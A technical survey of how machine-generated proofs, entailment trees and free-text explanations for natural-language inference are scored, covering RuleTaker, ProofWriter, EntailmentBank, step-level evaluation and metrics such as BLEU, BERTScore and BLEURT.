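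$$\text{score}(\hat{P}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{P} = P_i \text{ for some } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Such a strict rule works here because the proof refers to sentences by number, so there is nothing to paraphrase. PRover doesn't generate intermediate conclusions, and Tafjord and colleagues ignored them when comparing it with ProofWriter. The rule would be useless for free text, because a good paraphrase of the reference would score 0. It is also much less suitable for EntailmentBank, where systems have to generate intermediate sentences, which can be worded in different ways.

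Exact matching also requires a list of every correct proof. Suppose the text about Charlie also contained "Charlie is big" and "Big people are young". "Charlie is young" would then have a one-step proof as well as the two-step one, and a scorer that had only one of them would reject the other. Saha and colleagues give full credit for matching any correct proof. They can do this because the texts are small enough for a solver to find every proof, though some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000.

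The score doesn't show how wrong an incorrect proof is. On average, PRover found six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof, but a proof with one missing arrow scores 0, the same as a random one. This scoring is right for checking whether a proof is correct, but it discards information that would help in comparing two weak systems.

The averages also need careful reading because they include questions with no proof, for which "None" counts as the correct proof. These make up about 8,000 of the 20,000 questions in Tafjord and colleagues' revised closed-world test set. The all-at-once version scored 97.2% overall, but about 96% on the questions that have a proof.

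### What a step leaves out

An arrow from fact 1 to rule 1 means that the fact satisfies the rule. The proof doesn't record that "someone" in the rule stands for Charlie, or what kind of inference connects the two. Abzianidze asks how one could tell whether a model matched the fact to the rule's condition or picked the rule by accident, and gives an example based on a RuleTaker text:

- Fact: The cat likes the rabbit.
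- Rule: Anyone who likes the bald eagle doesn't like the rabbit.
- Conclusion: The cat does not like the bald eagle.

One can't apply this rule forwards, because its condition is about liking the bald eagle and the fact is about liking the rabbit. One has to reason backwards. If the cat liked the bald eagle, it wouldn't like the rabbit, but it does, so it doesn't like the bald eagle. Logicians call this modus tollens:

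$$\frac{A \to \neg B \qquad B}{\neg A}$$

People are known to find it hard to apply a rule backwards. If a proof of such a step only links the fact and the rule, it looks the same as one that applies the rule forwards, so readers have to work out the difficult part themselves.

RuleTaker's solver never reasons this way, because it only goes from conditions to conclusions. It would still label the conclusion true, but only through negation as failure, because nothing in the text proves that the cat likes the bald eagle. ProofWriter's open-world setting doesn't allow negation as failure, so by Tafjord and colleagues' definition the label should be "unknown", although the conclusion follows in classical logic. This has produced labels that are wrong by classical standards. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) lists six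 open-world questions labeled "unknown" whose statements can be proved true or false, at least some of them by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction.

A model could therefore master these datasets without having to prove anything by contradiction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a problem where GPT-5 had to derive "A and C" from four premises. The hard part is proving A, which requires a proof by contradiction that includes a modus tollens step. GPT-5's plan focused on showing that A implies C, which is easy, and treated proving A as an afterthought.

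Other kinds of inference are missing too. The rules have at most one variable, so they can't express that a father's father is a grandfather. They also can't have "or" in their conclusions, and they can't use "most". People reading NLI pairs make such inferences all the time.

The sentences are as limited as the logic, and Clark and colleagues tried to improve them with ParaRules, a collection of 40,000 questions. They paid crowd workers to rewrite the facts and rules in their own words, producing sentences like "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The best model trained only on template sentences answered 67% of the ParaRules test questions correctly. With ParaRules in its training data, a model reached 98.8%, and about 95% of PRover's proofs were correct. But the workers changed only the wording, so the randomly generated facts and rules, and the proofs built from them, stayed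 the same.

The rewriting also made the logic less strict, because more natural language brought back gaps that the templates had removed. For example, "Charlie has green teeth" counts as "Charlie is green", though Clark and colleagues admit that this doesn't follow deductively.

### Attacks, harder problems and newer models

A model can score highly on random texts without having learned to reason. In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to trick a RuleTaker model that had 99.3% accuracy. The attacker could delete sentences, negate the statement, or replace a fact with a rule from which the fact still followed. After each change, a solver worked out the correct label.

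The solver must correct the labels because common attacks swap in synonyms and keep the original label. If a rule mentions "smart", changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" breaks the proof. Two such attacks appeared to succeed more than 80% of the time, but their success rates were 10% and 22% once the solver had corrected the labels.

Gaskell and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 29% of questions with one attempt each. The rate was 19% where the proof used one sentence and 47% where it used three or more. In a common failure, the model kept its answer after the attacker deleted a fact that a long proof depended on. The model also confused rules such as "If someone is happy then they like John" and "If someone is happy then Anne likes John", so it struggled with matching variables, a step the proofs leave out. Further training on the altered questions raised accuracy on them from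 71% to 97%, but this doesn't show how the model would do against a new attacker.

The problems are also easy for a computer. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, converted RuleTaker questions into satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of sentences can all be true together. A text $\Gamma$ entails a statement $s$ exactly when adding the opposite of $s$ makes this impossible:

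$$\Gamma \models s \iff \Gamma \cup \{\neg s\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

A standard solver could answer the typical RuleTaker question without guessing a value or backtracking. Richardson and Sabharwal then generated harder questions in the same style by sampling random problems from the range where about half are satisfiable. The accuracy of models trained on RuleTaker fell from about 98% to 58–60% on these questions, where guessing gets 50%. Models trained on other hard problems of this kind averaged above 90%, so the easy training data explain much of the drop. Even those models fell to 52–59% on problems with 50 variables, after training on problems with at most 12.

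More recent models have little difficulty at RuleTaker's depths, at least with short texts. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) wrote similar problems in Prolog, a logic programming language, with depths up to 22. Four open models averaged 98% at depth 4, but 77% at the same depth with longer programs of about 2,600 tokens. Most of the eight models tested were near chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, got 67% right at depth 20, where a Prolog interpreter solves the problem in half a second.

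The models' explanations were less accurate than their answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made each unprovable question by altering one fact in a provable one, so a good explanation of "unprovable" has to name the missing fact. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times but named the missing fact only 34 times. In 21 cases it blamed facts that were provable, and in the rest it was vague or gave no reason. These counts are based on summaries of its reasoning, because OpenAI keeps the full reasoning private, and GPT-5.5 did most of the classifying itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose reasoning is public, named the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. It also called 97 of the 100 provable statements unprovable, so most of its correct answers probably came from answering "unprovable" to nearly everything.

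One remedy, which doesn't always help, is to have the model translate the text into formal code and leave the reasoning to a solver. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with plain-text reasoning on 66 tasks, and most models did better with plain text.

A solver also can't correct a bad translation. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a system of this kind changed 378 answers on three datasets, including ProofWriter, and 52 of the changes were wrong. In 41 of the 52, the formulas contradicted each other, so the solver could prove anything and returned "true". Only two of the 41 were ProofWriter questions, probably because template sentences are easy to translate. Some contradictions came from sentences that the model added, such as "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice". This means that a proof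 is missing, but the system translated it into a formula that can never be true.

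## Writing and scoring entailment trees: EntailmentBank

A program made up all of RuleTaker's facts and rules, so a solver can prove its statements. EntailmentBank applies a similar tree format to real knowledge, so people had to write the trees. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents 1,840 trees, each explaining the answer to a school science question. The root of a tree is the hypothesis, which combines the question and its correct answer into one statement. The leaves are known facts, and the nodes in between are conclusions the annotators wrote.

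### How annotators built the trees

The questions come from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. Most of the facts come from WorldTree, a collection of about 9,000 one-sentence facts for explaining such questions. For each question, a program gave the annotator a shortlist of facts that might be relevant. The annotator picked the useful ones, combined some of them into an intermediate conclusion, and worked upwards until they reached the hypothesis. If the shortlist lacked a necessary fact, they added it. A second person reviewed every step.

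Three trained students wrote the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question and roughly 600 paid hours in all. This is why EntailmentBank is so much smaller than e-SNLI. The trees contain 5,881 steps in total. An average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, but half the trees have one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

The most important authoring rule was that each step should make a single inference, such as joining two facts or applying one rule. Its conclusion had to be something "a person would typically infer" from the nodes directly beneath it. Annotators also had to include all the knowledge a young child would need. Under these rules, the e-SNLI explanation about the pickup truck would need a leaf stating that a pickup is a truck.

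EntailmentBank covers only entailment, because the annotators explained only correct answers. Some of those answers are negative, as with "Can a person see someone in a dark room?", so the tree has to prove a negative statement. A tree could explain a contradiction in the same way, by deriving "The woman is not sleeping" from the fact that she is playing the violin. Neutral pairs cannot be explained this way, because neither the hypothesis nor its negation follows from the premise.

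### Six kinds of inference

Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 random steps from the training trees into six kinds. The table gives the share of each kind and shortened versions of the examples from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. The paper's reported shares add up to 101%.

| Kind of inference | Share | Facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Light that hits a reflective object is reflected. A mirror is a reflective object. | Light that hits a mirror is reflected. |
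| Inference from a rule | 33% | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics. | Rhinoceroses and horses may share an ancestor. |
| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | Animals need warmth as winter comes. Thick fur can keep an animal warm. | Thick fur can keep an animal warm as winter comes. |
| Class from properties | 4% | A compound consists of two or more chemically combined elements. Sodium chloride consists of two. | Sodium chloride is a compound. |
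| Property inheritance | 4% | An animal's shell is usually hard. Something hard can be used for protection. | An animal's shell is usually hard for protection. |
| Sequence | 3% | Translation follows transcription. Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA. Translation takes it from RNA to proteins. | Genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins. |

Substitution and rule application make up three quarters of the sample. The violin example is also a substitution, since "instrument" replaces "violin". RuleTaker's steps, by contrast, all apply a rule.

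### Comparing a generated tree with the reference

A program can check whether a model used the right facts, because every fact in the input has a number. The intermediate conclusions are harder to compare because the model writes them itself. Dalvi and colleagues pair them up by the facts they rest on. If $A$ is the set of leaves beneath a generated conclusion and $B$ is the set beneath a conclusion in the annotators' tree, the Jaccard similarity of the two is

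$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one conclusion rests on facts 1 and 2 and another on facts 1, 2 and 3, their similarity is 2/3. The program pairs each generated conclusion with the most similar one in the reference tree, regardless of wording, or with a blank if no conclusion there shares a fact with it.

The program then computes four scores:

- **Leaves:** whether the two trees use the same facts.
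- **Steps:** whether the steps have the same inputs. A step counts as correct only if its inputs match those of the paired step exactly.
- **Intermediates:** whether the paired conclusions mean the same. They count as matching if BLEURT, a trained similarity metric, gives them more than 0.28.
- **Overall:** 1 if everything above is correct, and 0 otherwise.

For leaves, steps and intermediates, the program reports an F1 score,

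$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of generated items that are correct and $R$ is the share of reference items that the model recovered.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the BLEURT threshold using part of a set of 300 hand-labelled pairs. They report that BLEURT accepted 88% of the good sentences and rejected 80% of the bad ones. If the errors are independent, BLEURT has only about a 68% chance of accepting all three good intermediate conclusions in a tree ($0.88^3 \approx 0.68$).

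The steps score causes a bigger problem. Dalvi and colleagues give an abstract example in which the reference tree draws the hypothesis from three facts at once, and the model does it in two steps:

```
Reference:  1 & 2 & 3 -> hypothesis

Generated:  1 & 2 -> new conclusion
            new conclusion & 3 -> hypothesis
```

Suppose that, in the genetics example in the table, a model combines facts 1 and 2 into "Translation follows the flow of genetic information from DNA to RNA", and then adds fact 3 to reach the final conclusion. Its reasoning is valid, and arguably follows the one-inference rule better than the annotators' version. Both trees use the same three facts, so the leaves score is 100%. But the generated steps have the inputs {1, 2} and {new conclusion, 3}, while the reference step has {1, 2, 3}. Neither generated step matches, so the steps score and the overall score are both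 0%.

### Results from 2021

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks, which differ in what the model receives besides the hypothesis. In the easiest, it gets exactly the facts in the reference tree. In the next, irrelevant sentences are mixed in, for a total of about 30. In the hardest, it has to find the facts in the whole corpus. They trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to write out trees as lines of text, much as ProofWriter does. These are its test scores, in percent:

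| Input | Leaves F1 | Steps F1 | Intermediates F1 | Whole tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| Reference facts and distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

The drop on the whole corpus is partly due to retrieval. The corpus was too large for the model's input, so a separate program picked 25 sentences, which included only 66.1% of the necessary facts on average.

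Most of the fully correct trees were very small. With distractors, the model got 79% of the one-step trees right, 18% of the two-step trees, and only 3 of the 169 trees with three or more steps. A one-step tree has no intermediate conclusions, so the model only has to choose the right facts. On the easiest task, it receives only those facts, so a program that joined all the sentences in a single step, without reading them, would get every one-step tree right. These trees make up 26% of the test set, so the model's score of 35.3% is only about ten points better than that program's.

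### Why one reference tree is too few

However, the automatic score rejected many good trees. Dalvi and colleagues had people grade 50 of the trees generated from the reference facts alone. The graders accepted 58%, while automatic matching accepted about 35% on the whole test set. With a sample of 50, the true share could plausibly be between 44% and 71%, but even the low end is well above 35%. The graders judged validity in the everyday sense, so the 58% doesn't measure how many trees would pass as formal proofs.

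To use one reference tree for scoring, Dalvi and colleagues had to assume that no other valid tree was possible, apart from reorderings of the same steps. They took some precautions, such as removing facts very similar to the reference facts from the whole-corpus task, so that a model couldn't build a different tree from them. But this doesn't stop a model from arranging the same facts differently. If every step combines at least two nodes, four facts can form 26 different trees and five can form 236, and the average tree in EntailmentBank has between four and five leaves. Most of these arrangements would contain bad steps, but there is no reason to expect that only one would be valid. For a question about a chocolate bar melting in the sun, the model produced a valid tree with the same leaves as the reference and still scored 0% on steps.

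PRover's scorer could rely on a solver's list of every correct proof, but no solver can produce such a list for sentences about chocolate.

Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 trees that didn't match the reference and judged about a quarter of them to be valid. About half had wrong or missing leaves. For example, a tree about mosquitoes left out the fact that they eat animal blood. In about a fifth, the tree had the right facts but combined them badly. For the question about the dark room, the model generated the conclusion that a person outside could see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain.

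Larger explanations have the same problem, even when nobody scores the order of the steps. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied WorldTree's explanations, which contain six facts on average. One question asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model produced a different explanation, that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation is good, but it scored zero because it shares no facts with the reference.

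Jansen and colleagues asked experienced science teachers to rate the facts most likely to be useful for each question, and collected about 126,000 ratings. The teachers found 80,600 relevant facts that weren't in the reference explanations, or about 18 per question. They agreed only moderately on relevance (kappa = 0.46), but 88% of their disagreements were by one point on a four-point scale.

Even with these ratings, automatic scoring was too harsh. Jansen and colleagues compared it with manual grading of relevance and completeness for three systems on 50 questions. Relevance is the share of facts in an explanation that bear on the question. For completeness, the automatic score required all the important reference facts, while the human grader checked whether the explanation led from question to answer without significant gaps.

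| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, manual | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates facts (T5) | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| Ranks facts (BERT) | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Fills in hand-made schemas | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

The schema system gave complete explanations twice as often as the T5 system by the automatic score, but the two were equal by the manual score. These results suggest that one can't use a fixed reference to compare systems, at least for large explanations, because it lowers some systems' scores more than others.

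### Later tree generators

Later systems mostly build the tree one step at a time. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) alternates between retrieving facts and generating a step, while *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) uses a verifier to guide the search for steps. Both kept Dalvi and colleagues' scores, which assume a single correct tree.

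Building trees step by step increased the share of fully correct trees mainly when the model had to find the facts itself. *RLET* (2022), which trains a step-by-step generator by reinforcement learning, reports that 6.9% of the generator's trees were fully correct when it had to find facts in the whole corpus, compared with 2.9% for T5-11B. When the input contained only the reference facts, the two models performed about the same, at 34.8% and 35.3%.

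General-purpose language models did no better at first. In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 three example trees and had it search for a proof step by step. Their best method reached an F1 of 35.5% for choosing the right facts (the leaves) and 18.1% for the proof. T5-11B had scored higher than 35.5% on leaves in all three tasks. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have known less school science than T5-11B. But T5-11B had been trained on 1,313 of the annotators' trees, so it had many more chances to learn which facts they included and how they divided up their steps, which is partly what a score against their trees measures.

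GPT-4 had trouble with long proofs, though. Its proof F1 fell from 15.7% at depth 3 to 1.9% at depth 5 when the reference proof was a simple chain. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to build trees from text, tables and images, and the main errors were again wrong leaves and wrong structure.

### Scoring the steps themselves

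If many trees can be valid, checking the steps of the generated tree makes more sense than comparing it with another tree. *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) checks only the last step. It counts a proof as successful if an entailment model gives the hypothesis a high enough score based on one of the generated conclusions. This accepts any arrangement of the facts, but the proof would still pass if that conclusion came from an invalid step.

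Checking every step requires a definition of a good one. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that the field never had a clear one. Earlier projects had simply asked annotators whether the reasoning went wrong, and the annotators drew the line in different places. Weir and colleagues instead had annotators score each step from 1 to 5 on several questions:

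- **Relevance:** does each premise make a difference to the conclusion?
- **Acceptability:** is each premise true?
- **Redundancy:** does each premise add anything to the others?
- **Sufficiency:** do the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion?

The sufficiency score is the final judgment on a step, and the other scores limit how high it can be. For example, a step with an irrelevant premise can get at most 4. In one step, the hypothesis is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide, and the premises are that the canyon has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. The premises are true, but they don't establish that erosion widened the canyon, so the step got a 2.

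Four of the researchers scored about 1,000 steps proposed by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on 79% of the steps, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets. They may have agreed more partly because they wrote the rules themselves and so probably applied them more consistently. Only 27% of the steps scored a 4 or 5, and 49% had at least one irrelevant premise.

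To score a whole tree $T$, Weir and colleagues take its weakest step:

$$\text{score}(T) = \min_{s \in T} \text{sufficiency}(s)$$

The two-step version of the genetics proof would no longer fail for differing from the reference, because each step would be scored separately. The rule also suits explanations better than an average would, because a proof fails if any step fails.

They used these criteria to build TreeWise, a system that searches for trees and filters out bad steps. They trained the filters on tens of thousands of steps scored by GPT-4, and the filters raised accuracy on EntailmentBank's questions from 72.8% to 79.2%. The trees' score also rose, from 71.6 to 75.2, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4 graded the finished trees too. The filters may have learned GPT-4's mistakes, and GPT-4's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.61 for science questions and 0.44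 for questions about Wikipedia).

More recent systems combine checks on single steps with checks on how the steps fit together. The simplest checks cover only the form of the tree. In *ARCHE* (2025), models extract trees of reasoning from scientific papers, and a program checks the structure and prompts the model to fix any errors. This structural check can't show that the steps in a well-formed tree are good.

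Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, go further. They split a model's written reasoning into segments, and a language model judges whether sets of earlier segments support each later one. A search then works backwards from each segment. If $s_1$ is the original question or case description, the rule is

$$s \text{ is supported} \iff s = s_1 \ \text{ or some set } P \text{ supports } s \text{ and every } p \in P \text{ is supported}$$

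This rule accepts any arrangement, and a single unsupported premise blocks a line of argument. Kohli and colleagues tested it on 305 segments of reasoning about 40 real medical cases, which physicians had labelled. When language models judged the segments directly, they caught only 4% to 41% of those the physicians considered problematic. Kohli and colleagues report that their method was more reliable, even when the same models judged the individual links.

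This method has two weaknesses as a check on explanations. It doesn't check facts, so a false statement can pass if it follows from earlier ones. It could also reject true background knowledge. For example, "A violin is an instrument" doesn't follow from the photo caption, so the search might find no support for it. An EntailmentBank tree can use such a fact as a leaf, but this method accepts only the original text as a starting point.

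A small model may be enough to judge the links. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) builds a graph from the outputs of a small entailment model and looks for patterns that indicate unsupported claims. On 390 generated answers, this method had a recall of 92.7%, against 91.5% for a language model acting as judge, and raised about 25% fewer false alarms. The same entailment model reached only 64% when it just compared pairs of texts. It gave claims containing an error a median entailment score of 0.986, almost as high as the 0.995 for correct claims. But it also tended to treat paraphrases as unsupported, which would be a problem for trees whose intermediate conclusions reword the facts.

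### What a step leaves unexplained

Even a tree that passes all these checks is open to Abzianidze's objection that its individual steps are unexplained. Several examples of the six kinds of inference illustrate the problem.

In the mirror example, a specific word replaces a general one, while in the violin example the general word replaces the specific one. Reversing either replacement would make the step invalid, but the tree has no way to mark which direction is allowed. The reader also has to know whether the sentence about compounds is a definition, because the step about sodium chloride works only if it is. If the sentence just described a property that all compounds have, other things might have it too, and the conclusion wouldn't follow.

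The step about shells isn't valid. Its premises are that shells are hard and that hard things can be used for protection, but its conclusion is that protection is the reason shells are hard. Hard things can also be used for hammering, and nobody would conclude that shells are hard for hammering. People probably accept the step because they already believe the conclusion.

Facts can hide gaps as well. Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of their model that writes all the sentences itself, including the leaves, and about 35% of a sample of its trees were valid and informative. One of the three they present as good examples explains why cheese won't melt in the fridge:

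1. Generated fact: If something is put in a cold place, it will remain cold.
2. Generated fact: A refrigerator is used for cooling things.
3. From 1 and 2: If something is put in a refrigerator, it will remain cold.
4. Generated fact: Cheese is put in the fridge.
5. From 3 and 4: The cheese will remain cold in the refrigerator.
6. Generated fact: Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures.
7. From 5 and 6: Cheese will not melt in the refrigerator.

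The tree is easy to follow and its conclusion is true. But line 6 is false, since an ice cube is cold and melts in a fridge. The conclusion depends on the fridge being colder than the melting point of cheese, and the tree doesn't mention melting points.

A reader who doubts a step could ask for a smaller one. Dalvi and colleagues tried this by cutting their trees into single steps and training a model to explain one statement at a time, so a user can ask it to explain any premise. This explains the premises but not why the conclusion follows from them, which requires stating the assumptions that connect the two. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) generates these missing premises, translates everything into logic and tests whether the claim follows. Adding several premises in sequence made the method better at recognising entailments, but the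 experiments only compared two fixed candidates for the missing premise, which is much easier than finding one from scratch. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) also cuts EntailmentBank's trees into single steps, and uses them to test whether the conclusion still follows after translation into logic.

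## Comparing free text with reference explanations

A program that scores entailment trees can check which numbered facts a model used. Free text has no numbered parts, so researchers who score it automatically usually measure how similar an explanation is to one that a person wrote. e-SNLI suits this method because every validation and test pair has three human explanations. The similarity scores were developed mainly for machine translation, where it is much safer to assume that a text close to the reference is good.

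### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, judge a machine translation by how close it is to professional human translations. Their metric, BLEU, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) also occur in a reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams in the candidate}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

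An n-gram can match at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without this limit, "violin violin violin" would get a perfect score for single-word matches against any reference that contains "violin".

The fraction $p_n$ doesn't fall when the candidate leaves things out, so a two-word candidate could get a perfect score. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the fractions by a brevity penalty, $BP$:

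$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N} \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the candidate's length, $r$ is the reference length closest to $c$, and $N$ is usually 4. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "A violin is an instrument" and $N$ is 2. The false explanation "An instrument is a violin" has all five of the reference's words, and two of its four word pairs match ("an instrument" and "a violin"). It is also the right length, so its score is

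$$1 \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac{5}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{4}} \approx 0.71$$

The same calculation for some other candidates gives:

| Candidate | Matching words | Matching pairs | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instrument is a violin | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A violin is not an instrument | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A violin is a musical instrument | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.52 |
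| A violin | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Violins are musical instruments | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.78 | 0 |

The two false explanations score highest, and one of the two good ones scores 0. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, acknowledges that a translation sharing no words with the references scores 0 however fluent it is. More references would help. If "Violins are musical instruments" were a second reference, the last candidate would score 1, but the false candidates would still score 0.71.

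With the usual $N$ of 4, all five candidates would score 0, because none shares a four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU avoids this by adding the matches over a whole test set before dividing. Versions for single sentences add a small correction to the counts, but a typical e-SNLI explanation has only about 11 words, so one or two four-word matches can change its score a lot.

### BERTScore and BLEURT

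Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give an example of how exact matching goes wrong. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric compares meanings instead of spellings. The language model BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence. If the vectors for the reference's words are $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_m$ and those for the candidate's words are $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_k$, the recall $R$ and the precision $P$ are

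$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i}\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

The vectors all have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. $R$ measures how much of the reference the candidate covers, and $P$ measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. The overall score, $F$, combines the two as the $F_1$ score for entailment trees does. An optional weighting makes rare words such as "violin" count more than "a" or "is".

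In practice, even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by measuring the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences and replacing $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$, and likewise for $P$ and $F$. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. BERTScores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same language model and the same rescaling, if any.

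BERTScore should rate "Violins are musical instruments" as similar to the reference, because "violins" is close to "violin" and "instruments" to "instrument". The reversed sentence is harder to catch because all its words also appear in the reference, so only the effect of word order on the vectors can lower the score. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than older metrics on a set of deliberately misleading paraphrases. However, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, warn that metrics of this kind can rate a sentence and its negation as similar.

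BLEURT, the metric that Dalvi and colleagues used to match conclusions in entailment trees, is itself a trained model. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained it in two stages, starting from BERT. They first made 6.5 million sentence pairs by altering text from Wikipedia. They blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, or dropped words at random. The model learned to predict several properties of each pair, such as its BLEU score, its BERTScore and whether an NLI model judged that the original entailed the altered version. In the second stage, it learned to predict human ratings of translations by minimising the squared error

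$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the human rating of the $i$-th of $M$ translations and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. The result can be negative, and for e-SNLI explanations it usually is.

Training on entailment may help BLEURT detect a reversal or a negation. But BLEURT was also trained on human ratings of translation quality, so it estimates how well an explanation restates the reference. It will probably give a low score to a good explanation that offers a different reason.

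### Why translation is the easier case

In early tests of BLEU, Papineni and colleagues report correlations with human judgments of 0.99 for translations from Chinese and 0.98 for translations from Arabic. Each figure is based on the average scores of only five translators, three machines and two people, so a high correlation mostly required separating poor systems from good translators. BLEU agrees much less with human judgments of single sentences. On translations from a 2017 competition, Sellam and colleagues found average sentence-level correlations of 0.475 for BLEU, 0.768 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT.

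Translation suits these metrics because the source sentence fixes what the translation has to convey. Two good translations may differ in word choice and order, but they will share many words. An NLI pair doesn't fix the content of its explanation. *e-ViL* (2021), a study of explanations for questions about images, gives the example of a picture of a happy girl. A good explanation of why she seems happy could mention either her broad smile or the goal her team has just scored. These reasons share almost no words, and neither is a paraphrase of the other.

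An e-SNLI test pair shows this effect on the scores. The premise describes a man playing the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis has him performing a mime act while angry people glare at him. The reference is a 23-word sentence that covers both conflicts. One model wrote "Happy people are not angry people", which is enough to explain the contradiction if the captions describe the same people. Another wrote "the man is either playing the accordion or a mime". With $N = 2$ and this reference alone, the first explanation scores 0.03 and the second 0.23. Most of the difference comes from the brevity penalty, which greatly lowers the score of a six-word answer. Even without it, the first would score 0.52 and the second 0.84, just because the second model picked the conflict that takes up more of the reference.

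### The e-SNLI test

Camburu and colleagues tested BLEU when they released e-SNLI in 2018. For each test pair, they scored the third human explanation and their model's explanation against the first two human explanations. The human explanations got 22.51 and the model's got 22.40, so by this measure the model explained about as well as a person.

When Camburu and colleagues graded their model's explanations by hand, only 34.68% were correct, even with partial credit. This percentage covers only the 80 of the first 100 test pairs for which the model predicted the right label. If the other 20 explanations count as wrong, the share falls to about 28%. By the same grading, about 90% of the human explanations in e-SNLI are correct. The researchers concluded that BLEU wasn't reliable for this task and used manual grading from then on.

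But they also report results for two other systems, which wrote the explanation before choosing the label. The second had an attention mechanism, which let it access every word of the pair as it wrote.

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Correct by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, then explanation | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
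| People | 22.51 | about 90% |

The three systems have the same order in both columns, so BLEU might rank systems correctly even though it can't show whether an individual explanation is correct. The evidence is thin, because three systems would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The gaps in BLEU also don't match the gaps in correctness. A rise of 1.7 BLEU points came with a rise of 15 percentage points in correct explanations, and a rise of 3.4 came with a rise of 14.

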